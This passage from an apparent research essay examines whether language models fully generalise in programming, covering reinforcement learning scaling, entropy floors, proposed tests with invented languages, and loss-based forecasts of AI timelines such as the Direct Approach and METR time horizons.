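The model had solved almost none of the combined problems before training and never trained on the combinations, so this is real generalisation. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining skills is easier in code than in mathematics because a program can simply include code for both.

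The failures on unusual motion are strange, because a program that calculated every collision correctly should also work when the ball repeats its path. Sun and colleagues think that these cases require a new kind of solution. The model may instead have learned to write simulations that are accurate enough for typical cases but not for all valid ones, in which case it can appear to have mastered the domain when it has not.

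Other studies also find that reinforcement learning is better at combining skills than at creating them. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers with arithmetic. The models then solved problems with more numbers and with arrangements of steps they had not seen, though some arrangements remained difficult. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models learned to answer questions that combined several facts in new ways, but only if they had first learned the basic skills involved.

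*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) makes the same point about code for graphics chips. If a model can't write programs that compile, nearly every reward is zero, so the researchers started from a model that was already good at programming.

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trained a model on programs with proofs of their own correctness, rewarding it according to a proof checker's verdicts. The model's success rate on held-out problems in DafnyBench, a test of such programs, rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. It also improved in a proof language not used in this training. But the system included a separate model specialised in proofs, so the scores don't measure one model's skill alone.

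### Does it scale?

Reinforcement learning might be too expensive to take models much further, even if it can teach them new skills. Toby Ord argues this in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), based on charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model (a model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers).

Giving o1 100 times as much compute to produce its answers raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training. The later model o3 roughly fits this pattern, since its score rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

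Ord then compares this with the step from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times as much pre-training compute. Earlier studies estimated that a similar gain would require about 1,000 times as much compute when the model answers, which is three tenfold increases. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases, it would require about a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

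The early gains added little to the total cost of training because reinforcement learning was a tiny part of it. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pre-training, increasing it tenfold multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord also argues that most of its benefit comes from letting models use longer reasoning well. In one comparison, a reasoning model used about 30 times as many tokens as its predecessor, and the extra tokens accounted for most of the improvement. Developers pay for those tokens every time somebody uses the model.

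Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that much of the gain comes through longer reasoning, but it treats the factor of 10,000 with caution. Ord read his slopes from a few points on company charts, and better algorithms can change those slopes. In one study at a much smaller scale, a newer method improved more than twice as fast with compute as GRPO. The cost of reaching a given score also falls over time. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at roughly a third of the price.

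Epoch AI also points out that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of reasoning. Comparing slopes on a test that a model can already partly solve doesn't capture this. Models have continued to improve quickly since Ord wrote, but developers don't publish enough about their training to show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Ord's evidence is also mostly about mathematics, and the slopes for code could be different.

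### What is left of a loss threshold

The DELTA experiments are hard to reconcile with a threshold that depends on pre-training loss alone. Every run on the HAS puzzles started from the same model, with the same pre-training loss, but the model learned nothing with one reward and mastered the puzzles with another.

A weaker version of the threshold could still be true. A model has to be good enough after pre-training to earn some reward, and a lower loss generally makes that more likely. For a fixed method of reinforcement learning, there might be a loss below which the method starts to work. But average loss would be a poor way to locate that point for a rare skill. The success rate on the task is more informative, though even that did not distinguish Yang's two problems, one of which the model learned to solve reliably while it lost the ability to solve the other.

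If the same model can score 20% or 80% depending on how long it reasons, a threshold for mastery also has to specify how much reasoning the model may use.

Next-token loss may be more useful when developers measure it on worked solutions to hard problems, where many more of the tokens depend on the skill they want the model to learn. Yue and colleagues found that a small model could learn to solve problems beyond its previous range by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, which is still next-token prediction. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) applies this approach to a model with 550 billion parameters, training it on 477,642 solutions written by another model, with no further reinforcement learning on code.

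## How could one test whether a domain has been fully generalised?

A model that scores 100% on a programming benchmark may still fail on valid programs that the benchmark leaves out. To test for full generalisation, researchers have to look for those failures. They would need to define the domain, compare the model's loss with the entropy floor, test the model on rare inputs as well as common ones, alter familiar problems, make problems longer and harder, and withhold part of the domain from training. Most of these checks can show that a model has not fully generalised, but none can prove that it has.

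### Defining the domain

Checking whether a model handles every valid input requires a way to decide which inputs are valid. For a programming language, a formal specification defines which programs are valid and what each one does. The alternative is a generator, a program that produces valid inputs.

Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, built a generator for formulas in one variable. Each formula is built from x with at most six operations, chosen from the four arithmetic operations, sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root. A network receives 1,000 inputs with their outputs and has to write a formula that fits them. The domain is small enough that the researchers could list all of its formulas, which numbered in the millions. This let them measure how far any test formula was from the training data, both in its structure and in the shape of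 its graph. Formulas with different structures can have the same graph, as x + x − x and x do.

Nobody could list every Python program, but a generator could produce valid ones up to a chosen length, and running them would give the correct outputs. No generator can do the same for good software designs, so these methods apply only to tasks whose answers a computer can check.

### Finding the entropy floor

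To measure a model's excess loss, researchers need to know the floor, and the constant E in a scaling law is not a reliable estimate of it. E is the loss that the fitted curve approaches as parameters and data grow without limit. If models of a certain design miss some pattern at every size, the loss from missing it becomes part of E. Arora and Goyal point out that one can't tell from a model's loss on a word how much of that loss is excess. Finding out would require asking people how predictable the word is.

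The floor also depends on how much preceding text the model can see. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) shows this with artificial puzzles in which the answer depends on two bits at particular positions. A model that can see only seven bits can't solve a puzzle that needs the ninth, so its lowest possible loss is higher. The floor depends on context in ordinary text too, where a model's loss gives only an upper bound on the remaining entropy, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* notes.

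*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), for example, assumes a floor of 0.593 bits per byte of text, extrapolated from the losses of published models. The best of those models, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638, so a floor much above that is unlikely for this text and context length, but the floor could easily be below 0.593. Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, think that getting accurate estimates from ordinary language models takes too much compute to be feasible for now, and propose a different architecture that estimates the entropy of each token.

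If a generator produces the text, researchers can calculate the floor exactly. Suppose that it writes lines like this:

```python
print(6 - 3)  # 3
```

It chooses each of the two numbers at random from 1 to 8, and chooses plus or minus with equal probability. Each number carries 3 bits and the sign carries 1. These choices determine the rest of the line, including the result in the comment, so the floor is 7 bits per line. A model that averages 7.4 bits has an excess of 0.4 bits. If all of that excess is on the result, the model typically gives the right answer a probability of 76%.

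*Learning Context-Free Languages with Nondeterministic Stack RNNs* (2020) uses a version of this that works for more complicated grammars. It computes the loss of the true distribution on the test strings and subtracts it from the network's loss on the same strings. If the sample is unusually predictable, both losses fall and the difference changes little.

A loss clearly above the floor on the results would show that the model hasn't mastered the arithmetic, but an average loss only slightly above it wouldn't show mastery, because rare cases barely affect the average. Reizinger and colleagues show that even models at the floor are guaranteed to behave identically only if every possible beginning of a text has a nonzero probability. The generator should therefore give every valid program some chance of appearing.

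Training a model to the lowest possible loss can be difficult even when researchers know what that loss is. In *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026), Transformers trained on an artificial grammar never quite reached it on one task, although the researchers tried many training settings.

### Comparing rare inputs with common ones

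*Quantifying Generalization Complexity for Large Language Models* (Qi, Luo et al., 2024) cites several studies in which models did worse on problems whose terms or patterns were less common in the training data. If a model's developers have published its training data, as with Pythia and OLMo3, researchers can count how often each kind of input occurs and plot accuracy against frequency. If the model had fully generalised, its accuracy would be close to 100% at every frequency.

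If performance falls as inputs get rarer, the reason may just be that rare inputs are harder. Programmers use `len` more often than they write recursive functions with three arguments, and `len` is also easier. One solution is to compare problems that need the same steps but contain numbers or combinations that differ in frequency. A better one is to set the frequencies experimentally. Researchers could invent 100 simple functions and randomly decide which ones appear 10 times in the training data and which appear 10,000 times, so that both groups are equally difficult on average. Huang's team did something similar when they inserted made-up puzzles into ordinary text at different rates.

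No model could deduce what an invented function does from its name, so the prompt should define it. Otherwise the experiment would measure how well the model remembers definitions rather than whether it can apply them.

Small slopes are hard to detect. With 400 questions in each group, a fall from 99% to 97% is about two standard errors, barely enough to distinguish it from chance.

### Changing the wording and the rules

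Renaming a program's variables or reordering its independent functions should not change a model's answer, but changing what an operator means should. A model needs to pass both checks, because one that ignores every alteration would pass only the first.

Results on altered Python suggest that older models often fall back on the usual meaning of a familiar name. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this more systematically in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, using C\*, a small language that resembles C. They gave 11 models the language's complete formal rules and a program, and asked for the final values of the program's variables. One version of the rules swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that `+` meant subtraction. Another replaced the usual symbols with ones from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script.

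Under the normal rules, the best models were up to 90% accurate. Accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points when the rules changed or the programs became more complex. When the models had to list every step of a program's execution, the best were right only 35% of the time.

The unfamiliar script might have been difficult partly because tokenisers split its characters into several tokens, which lengthened the median human-written program from 81 tokens to 142. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) therefore chose new symbols that were one token each. They also simplified the task so that the model only had to decide whether a program would run or break a rule, and if so, which rule.

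Marinov and colleagues made five faulty copies of each valid program, each with a different error, such as dividing by zero. For example, one program finds the integer square root of a number n, and one of its faulty copies sets n to 0 and then divides by it. A model that called everything valid would get all the originals right and all the copies wrong. The models still did especially badly under altered rules, which suggests that splitting symbols into several tokens was not the main problem. All the models tested were open-source, though, so the results don't show how the strongest current systems would do.

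These results refute full generalisation only if the domain includes following new rules from a description. A model could fail all the altered versions and still handle every program in ordinary C\*.

### Making problems longer and harder

A model may have learned a method that works only for problems of the size it has seen. Researchers should increase length and complexity separately, because both make problems harder.

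Long programs also give a model more chances to make a mistake. A model that is right on 98% of programs with 20 steps makes about one mistake per 1,000 steps. At that rate, it would get 90% of programs with 100 steps right, and 36% of programs with 1,000. We would expect this gradual decline from a model that has the right method but occasionally makes mistakes. If accuracy instead collapsed just beyond the longest programs in the training data, the method probably didn't extend to longer ones. The domain also needs a maximum program length, because Veličković's team proved that most current Transformers must fail at some length even when copying zeros and ones.

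Qi and colleagues kept length roughly constant and increased complexity, which they measured by how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows as the input list gets longer. The tasks ranged from the easiest, such as finding the largest number in a list, to the hardest, such as finding numbers that add up to a given total, for which a simple search has to try every subset.

The researchers couldn't see the models' training data, so they asked each model to invent at least 10,000 examples and treated the numbers in them as familiar. Most of these numbers were below 100. They then made unfamiliar problems of the same length using other numbers up to 9,999. A model's score is its accuracy on the unfamiliar problems minus the amount by which it did better on the familiar ones. For example, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar problems and 80% on unfamiliar ones scores 0.7.

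| Model | Find the largest number, and similar | Sort a list, and similar | Find three numbers with a given sum | Find four numbers with a given sum | Find any subset with a given sum, and similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 0.547 | 0.226 | 0.042 | −0.009 | 0.018 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.974 | 0.989 | 0.768 | 0.517 | −0.008 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.847 | 0.516 | 0.262 |
| o1-mini | 1 | 0.998 | 0.979 | 0.949 | 0.68 |

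As the tasks became more complex, the gap in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar problems typically widened, then narrowed because the models eventually failed on both. A small gap is therefore evidence of generalisation only if accuracy is high. The gap tended to peak at a higher complexity for larger models, which Qi and colleagues interpret as larger models generalising further before they rely too heavily on memorisation.

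GPT-4o-mini's score at the hardest level is slightly negative, which means the model was more than twice as accurate on the familiar problems. Yet they also take its peak at this level as a sign of ability.

The unfamiliar numbers were also usually longer, so some of the gap may come from harder arithmetic. Comparing common and rare numbers with the same number of digits would avoid this problem. The models date from 2024 or earlier. The only reasoning model listed here, o1-mini, was already far ahead of the others on the hardest tasks.

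### Leaving part of the domain out of training

One test is to withhold part of the domain from training, so that a model can't do well on that part by memorising the answers. Voigt's team withheld the 20% of formulas furthest from the centre of their domain. Performance dropped by over 30% when a network trained on the rest had to write formulas with an unfamiliar structure. In a separate experiment, choosing training formulas that varied in both structure and behaviour improved accuracy on formulas from a different distribution from about 10% to 19%, with one attempt per formula. Both accuracies are low, so the study is better evidence for the method than for what large models can do.

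Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, withheld far more by training a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. They tested models trained on this kind of text with simple Python problems, putting a few other Python functions in the prompt as examples and giving each model 100 attempts at each problem. The models improved slowly with scale, but every correct answer was either one line long or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus.

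The researchers also trained models with the same design on modern web text, and these did far better. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* provides a modern counterpart to the 13-billion-parameter model, with the same architecture and amount of training compute. Part of the difference comes from errors in the scanned old texts, as well as from the missing code. With the same compute, training on conventional scans gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

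Withholding text completely is also difficult. Although the researchers filtered out later documents, the 13-billion-parameter model still contained information about the United Nations. Removing Python from a modern corpus would be even harder, because it appears in forum posts, textbooks and scientific papers.

A test that withholds part of a domain from training is fair only if that part can be worked out from the remaining data or from the prompt. If a model given a manual still fails where an otherwise identical model trained on the full corpus succeeds, the first model's knowledge of programming doesn't cover the whole domain.

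### How many tests are enough?

A model that fails on a share p of inputs has a probability of (1 − p)^n of passing n independent random tests. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If a model passes all n tests, its failure rate is therefore at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. Passing 300 tests shows that it fails on no more than about 1% of inputs, and lowering that limit to 0.01% takes 30,000.

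GPT-5.4's perfect score on 80 Befunge problems would give an upper limit of 3.75% on its failure rate. Sharma and colleagues use a slightly different method and get 4.6%. But the agent could reuse its files between problems, so the results weren't independent and neither limit strictly applies.

The limit also applies only to the distribution the tests come from. If one valid program in ten million triggers a fault, 300 random tests have a 0.003% chance of including one. Researchers can improve the odds by dividing the domain into types, such as programs with negative division or nested functions, and testing each type separately. With 50 types, they need about 690 tests per type, or 34,500 in all, to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% for every type.

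However many tests a model passes, it could still fail the next one. A deliberate search is better than random sampling at finding rare failures. Software developers use fuzzers, programs that generate large numbers of strange but valid inputs. Thimmaiah and colleagues built one for C\*. The median program it produced had 794 lines and conditions nested seven deep, while the median human-written program had 19 lines. A search can also change a program repeatedly, keeping the changes that lower the probability the model gives to the right answer. One confirmed failure shows that the model hasn't fully generalised in the domain. If the search finds none, the 3/n rule doesn't apply, because the inputs weren't a random sample.

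Studying a model's internals can reveal why it succeeds and where it is likely to fail, as it did for the small networks that Nanda's and Wang's teams analysed.

Researchers have found only pieces of such an explanation in large models. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) took a model's internal state from a prompt with one example in one programming language and inserted it while the model was working in another. The model wrote the correct program in the new language, so the state must have represented the computation in a form that languages could share. The researchers also gave models additional training on an invented algorithm, `vantril`, using only Python. The models could then, to some extent, write it in other languages.

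This is evidence against pure recall, but it doesn't show that a model always uses the shared representation, or that the representation is correct for unusual programs.

### A test with invented languages

Brainfuck is awkward to write as well as rare, so a fairer test would use several new languages that are all reasonably comfortable for a programmer, each less like Python than the last. Each program in the table subtracts 2 from the second item of the list 4, 7, 9 and prints the result. The list is already stored in `xs`, except in language E, where the numbers are written into the program.

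| Language | What differs from Python | Program that prints 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | `print(xs[1] - 2)` |
| B | Names of functions and keywords | `zub(xs[1] - 2)` |
| C | Grammar as well | `[zub [dif [nab xs 1] 2]]` |
| D | Some rules as well: lists count from 1, and assigning a list copies it | `[zub [dif [nab xs 2] 2]]` |
| E | No variables; commands act on a stack of values | `4 7 9 rid 2 dif zub` |

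In E, `rid` discards the top value, which leaves 7 on top. The program then pushes 2 onto the stack, subtracts it from 7 and prints the result.

The researchers would invent the languages after the model's training ended and choose names that are single tokens. They would write 300 problems, each with a solution of similar length in every language, and give the model a manual. Using the same problems for every language separates knowledge of the language from the ability to think of the algorithm. Each problem would start in a fresh session so the results are independent.

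In one task, the model would write a program, which a computer would check on many hidden inputs. In the other, it would predict what a program prints. For language D, the researchers would choose programs that would print something different under Python's rules, where list positions count from 0 and assignment doesn't copy a list. If the model's wrong answers match the outputs under Python's rules, it is probably applying those rules instead of D's.

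The model would do everything under three conditions: with no tools, with an interpreter for the new language, and with a full computer that also runs Python. The second condition rules out generators but still lets the model test its programs. An interpreter helps only if the model can work out what its mistakes mean. When Sharma and colleagues varied how many times an agent could run its code, from three to no limit, Claude Opus 4.6 improved with more runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near zero.

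Experienced Python programmers would attempt a random selection of the same problems, with the same manual and a time limit. If they also did worse in E, that would suggest that E is difficult in itself. A model whose performance dropped no more than theirs might have learned to program as well as people do, but it would still fall short of full generalisation in the strict sense.

| What the researchers measure | Mostly recall | Partial generalisation | Full generalisation |
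|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in A | High on familiar problems | High | Close to 100% |
| Change in B | Large fall | Small fall | No fall |
| Change in C | Almost complete failure | Moderate fall | No fall |
| Wrong answers in D | Mostly what Python's rules would give | Sometimes what Python's rules would give | Hardly any |
| Change in E | Almost complete failure | Larger fall than in D | No fall |
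| Effect of an interpreter | Small | Large | Small, as there is little to correct |
| Longer programs | Collapse beyond familiar lengths | More errors per step | Hardly any errors up to the maximum length |

The right-hand column describes a model without tools. A model that matched it only with access to a full computer would have fully generalised only as part of a system that includes Python. To find out how loss relates to full generalisation, researchers could take checkpoints from different points in one model's training, measure each one's loss on ordinary Python, and then give each one the test.

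Testing models on real languages would be a useful check, in case the invented ones are unrepresentative. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) tests models on Cangjie, a language they know little about, using problems meant to measure how well they learn the language separately from difficult algorithmic reasoning. The paper's agent, which explores the documentation and runs its code to check it, did better than models that were trained further on the language or given relevant documents in the prompt. The paper acknowledges that this approach depends on good documentation and informative error messages.

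### Does the domain keep changing?

The blogger shash42 argues in *Does "generalization" generalize?* that generalisation is a matter of how far a model can correctly extrapolate from what it has seen, rather than something it either has or lacks. How well a model generalises also depends on what people want from it. Once models become good at one kind of problem, people use them for new ones and discover new weaknesses. On this view, no model could ever fully generalise in a domain like software engineering.

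This is a good objection when the domain is everything people might want from a programmer, but it is much weaker when the domain is a fixed language. What people want from Python may change every year, but `-7 // 2` will still be −4 in the version the test specifies. The invented languages also fit the idea of a spectrum, since they show how accuracy changes with distance from Python.

shash42 also argues that developers can now train for a benchmark if they know only the kind of problem it contains, without seeing the problems themselves. They could do this with invented languages too, by generating thousands of similar ones. A model trained that way might really become good at learning new languages, but its score would no longer show how far ordinary pre-training had taken it. The researchers would have to keep the design of their languages secret and replace them after each use.

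## Can loss curves forecast when a domain will be mastered?

A forecast based on loss requires predicting loss from compute, and then performance from loss. Scaling laws handle the first step well when the new model resembles the ones used to fit the formula and is not much bigger. On program code, even the worse of the two formulas described earlier came within 3.5% of the actual loss. Predictions over many orders of magnitude are far less certain, and the formulas don't predict whether there will be enough text or how much training methods will improve.

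Predicting performance from loss is harder, because it isn't obvious what a model with a loss of 1.9 nats can do.

### How long a model could pass for a person

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, give the loss a meaning by asking how much text a judge would have to read to tell a model's writing from a person's. Their method, the Direct Approach, starts with an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely people and the model are to write each token:

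1. The judge begins with even odds that a person wrote the text.
2. After each token, the judge multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities. If people would write that token 20% of the time and the model 10%, the odds that a person wrote the text double.
3. On human text, the logarithm of this ratio averages out at the model's excess loss per token, Δ. The logarithm of the odds therefore grows by about Δ with each token.
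4. Reaching odds of R to 1 takes about n tokens, where

n ≈ ln(R) / Δ

The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so if the excess loss is 0.01 nats per token, it takes about 460 tokens to distinguish the model's text from real text with odds of 100 to 1. At Chinchilla's excess of 0.16 nats per token, it would take about 29.

Human judges need more text than an ideal judge would, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the number of tokens an ideal judge would need by a "slowdown" factor. They proposed measuring this factor by having volunteers reveal a text word by word until they are 90% sure who wrote it. Without such data, Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* relies on a poll of its own staff, whose median estimate was 53. With that slowdown, the model with an excess of 0.01 nats could pass for a person for about 24,000 tokens, which is longer than four average scientific papers. Barnett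 and Besiroglu assume that a model whose writing passes for an expert's for long enough is at least as competent as the expert. They then use the scaling law to estimate the compute needed to train such a model.

To pass for a person over ten times as much text, a model must cut its excess loss by a factor of ten, which takes about 3 million times as much compute with Hoffmann's constants, or about 400,000 times as much with the refitted ones.

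### What the Direct Approach assumes

In the post *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett argues that a model indistinguishable from a human can't have defects, because a judge could use them to identify it. This is true only of defects that show up in the text the judge reads. If a skill affects one token in a million, a judge who reads 24,000 tokens will probably never see it tested. A model could pass for a human programmer at that length and still fail on rare but valid programs. The method may give an upper limit on the compute required for ordinary competence, but not for full generalisation.

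The method also needs the excess loss, which is the loss minus the entropy floor. For the code model with a loss of 0.254 nats, an ideal judge would need about 130 tokens if Hoffmann's formula gives the correct floor, but only 18 if Farseer does.

A subtler problem is that a scaling law describes the loss on text written by people. Suppose a model matches human probabilities, except that it always puts 1% of its probability on tokens no person would write at that point. Its excess loss is 0.01 nats, so the judge needs 460 tokens of human text to be confident that a person wrote it. In text written by the model, one of these impossible tokens appears after about 100 tokens on average, and the judge is then certain that the model wrote it. Barnett and Besiroglu derive a separate formula for each case, but the scaling law gives the excess loss needed for the human-text formula only.

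The errors can also go in the other direction. A model can play Go far better than people while playing nothing like them, so a model may become competent well before its output is indistinguishable from a person's. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, therefore describes the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound on compute, not a forecast of when models will be transformative. A commenter on Barnett's post worried that developers may already have used nearly all the scientific papers they can get, in which case more text of other kinds could keep lowering the average loss without making models better at science.

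### What has become of the forecast

Epoch AI combined the compute requirement with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms to forecast when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI whose wide use would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Its page gives a 57% chance of arrival by 2030 and a median arrival year of 2029. Epoch AI cautions that these figures do not represent the authors' overall views, and it disabled the interactive version in March 2024.

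The forecast depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. In 2024, when the model's median was 2033, Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* reported what happened when its researchers changed these numbers.

| Change to the model | Median year |
|---|---|
| None | 2033 |
| Slowdown between 5 and 100, instead of 6.6 and 433 | 2039 |
| Slowdown between 2 and 5 | 2076 |
| Ten times as much text before the judge can tell | 2057 |

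(The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.) Better judges delay the forecast because a language model's text has to be closer to human text to fool them. In a separate version of the forecasting model, Convergence Analysis replaced Hoffmann's constants with the refitted ones. This correction to the curve fit, which involved no new evidence about AI, moved the median from 2054 to 2044 and reduced the compute required from about 10^36 to 10^34 operations.

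Barnett wrote in his post that the method would most likely be useless for forecasting transformative AI, though he hoped it would be a better starting point than existing models. Neither he nor Besiroglu later adopted the method's median forecast as his own. Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), a podcast listing, gives Besiroglu's expectation as 2045 or later. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, whose author had not listened to the recording, says Barnett expected a transformation in 10 to 15 years.

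### From loss to test scores

Researchers can plot models' test scores against their loss and extend the curve to predict scores at lower losses. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often this works by re-examining 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other tasks, scores got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit or showed no trend.

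The choice of text for measuring the loss also mattered. On a conversational question-answering test, models trained on one web corpus, RedPajama, did better at a given loss than models trained on another, C4, when the researchers measured the loss on C4. When they measured it on program code, the models trained on C4 did better. Details of the test could change the pattern too. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores followed a clean trend in one study but not in another that offered fewer answer choices and differed in other ways.

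The 39% comes from one set of models and tasks, so it is not a general success rate. Some trends may also exist but be hard to detect. In one group of models that Lourie and colleagues examined, scores on a test of yes-or-no questions showed no trend because the models' losses were too similar. A trend appeared in a group with a wider range of losses.

### Skipping the loss

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted accuracy directly to compute, using

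−log(Q) = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy (adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests), C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each test. They fitted the formula to smaller runs and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, the average error was 1.7 percentage points, or about 5% of the score. On LBPP, a harder set, it was 1.5 points, but that was 13% of the score because the scores were low. On the word problems in GSM8K, it was 5.6 points.

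Predicting the loss on the correct answers first, and then the score from that loss, gave an average relative error of 6.4–6.7% across all the tests, compared with 2.0% for the direct formula. The direct formula's advantage may be smaller, because its errors in the paper's results for individual tests average 4.7%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the advantage to errors in the predicted loss, which grow as they carry over into the predicted score.

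Their formula also assumes that accuracy reaches 100% with unlimited compute, so a good fit isn't evidence that models will master a domain. The formula does show how much compute the last few percent could take. If α were 0.3, going from 90% to 99% would take about 2,500 times as much compute, and going from 99% to 99.9% would multiply it by a similar factor again. The formula holds only for a fixed mixture of training text. Models trained on C4 alone stayed at chance on code and mathematics.

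Using the loss on each token instead of the average can also improve the forecasts. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict a language model's test scores over the last 80% of a training run. Its inputs are the model's scores from the first 20% and the probabilities that the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for conventional curves based on average loss, even though the researchers gave those curves the true future loss.

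Hu and colleagues also trained one version that used only past scores and another that added the average token probability. The version without the average was more accurate on eight of the ten tests for which they list results, so a single average may add very little when past scores are available. But this method predicts the later part of a training run that has already begun, which is much easier than predicting how a model will score before its training starts.

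### Predicting written solutions

Multiple-choice tests are a poor guide to programming, where a model has to write a whole solution. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) studied pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, on 128 maths problems from GSM8K. They used Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and predicted the results of the model trained with the most compute from those trained with less. For k = 1 and k = 100, a formula based on compute became reliable once the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. The error then levelled off at about 10%, measured on the logarithm of the pass rate.

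Even a curve that fits reasonably well can give wrong forecasts outside its range. For a single attempt, the fitted formula has a constant term of about 2, which implies that no amount of compute would raise the success rate above 14%. Yet Krajewski's larger models scored around 58% on the same benchmark, judging by the reported errors, with less than twice the compute of the largest Pythia model. This is probably because a tenth of their training text was worked mathematics. The Pythia curve would not have predicted the higher score because it assumes that the training text stays the same.

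Schaeffer and colleagues also tried a formula based on the probability a model assigns to a reference solution, which is a loss measured on task-relevant text. The formula's constants were stable even when it was fitted only to models that used about 100,000 times less compute than the target model. But its predictions were no more accurate overall, and forecasters would still have to predict that probability for a future model.

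None of these curves helps when every existing model scores at chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned such models, training them further on examples of the task. The fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher pre-training loss than models that saw only a few examples in a prompt, and more fine-tuning examples raised that loss further. The researchers fitted a curve to this shift and extended it down to the few examples in a prompt, to predict the loss at which a model will start to beat chance without fine-tuning. Du's team observed a threshold of this kind at 2.2 nats on its own corpus.

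On four tests, the predictions were within 0.1 nats of the actual point, often much closer. Snell and colleagues could make them using models trained with 1.9 to 4.3 times less compute than was needed to reach that point, which gives little warning. An error of 0.1 nats also isn't small, because under the refitted scaling law, reducing the excess loss from 0.26 to 0.16 nats takes about 15 times as much compute.

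They also applied the method to the programming problems in APPS, which are closer to the abilities developers will want to forecast. The method predicts only when models will start to solve such problems, not when they will solve all of them. It also requires enough examples for fine-tuning, which may not exist for a rare skill.

### The debate about timelines

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel presented these questions as a debate between a believer and a sceptic in his essay *Will scaling work?* (2023). The believer points out that models improve reliably on benchmarks as they grow. The sceptic replies that models already beat people at predicting the next token, so a falling loss doesn't show progress towards general intelligence. The sceptic also argues that developers will run out of text. Patel gave a tentative 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would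 lead to human-level AI by 2040.

The Direct Approach shows how serious the shortage of text could be. Barnett's central estimate was that transformative AI would take 10^30 to 10^35 operations with 2022 algorithms. At 20 tokens per parameter, training with the lower number of operations would require about 120 times as much text as the 15-trillion-token corpus mentioned earlier, and training with the higher number would require nearly 40,000 times as much.

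*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* narrowed the disagreement to whether scaling can fix language models' failures at planning and novel puzzles. If it can, human-level AI could arrive much sooner than if new ideas are needed. A November 2024 follow-up by the same author, *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners*, argued that recent results should move people considerably towards the shorter timeline, mainly because of the performance of o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

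That was a reasonable response to the evidence, but the evidence came from o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, and not from a loss curve. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 is better at programming. If the estimate is right, a forecast based on training compute alone would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

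### Forecasts that do without loss

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress in software by the length of the tasks models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts each model's chance of success from the time people took. A model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
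|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
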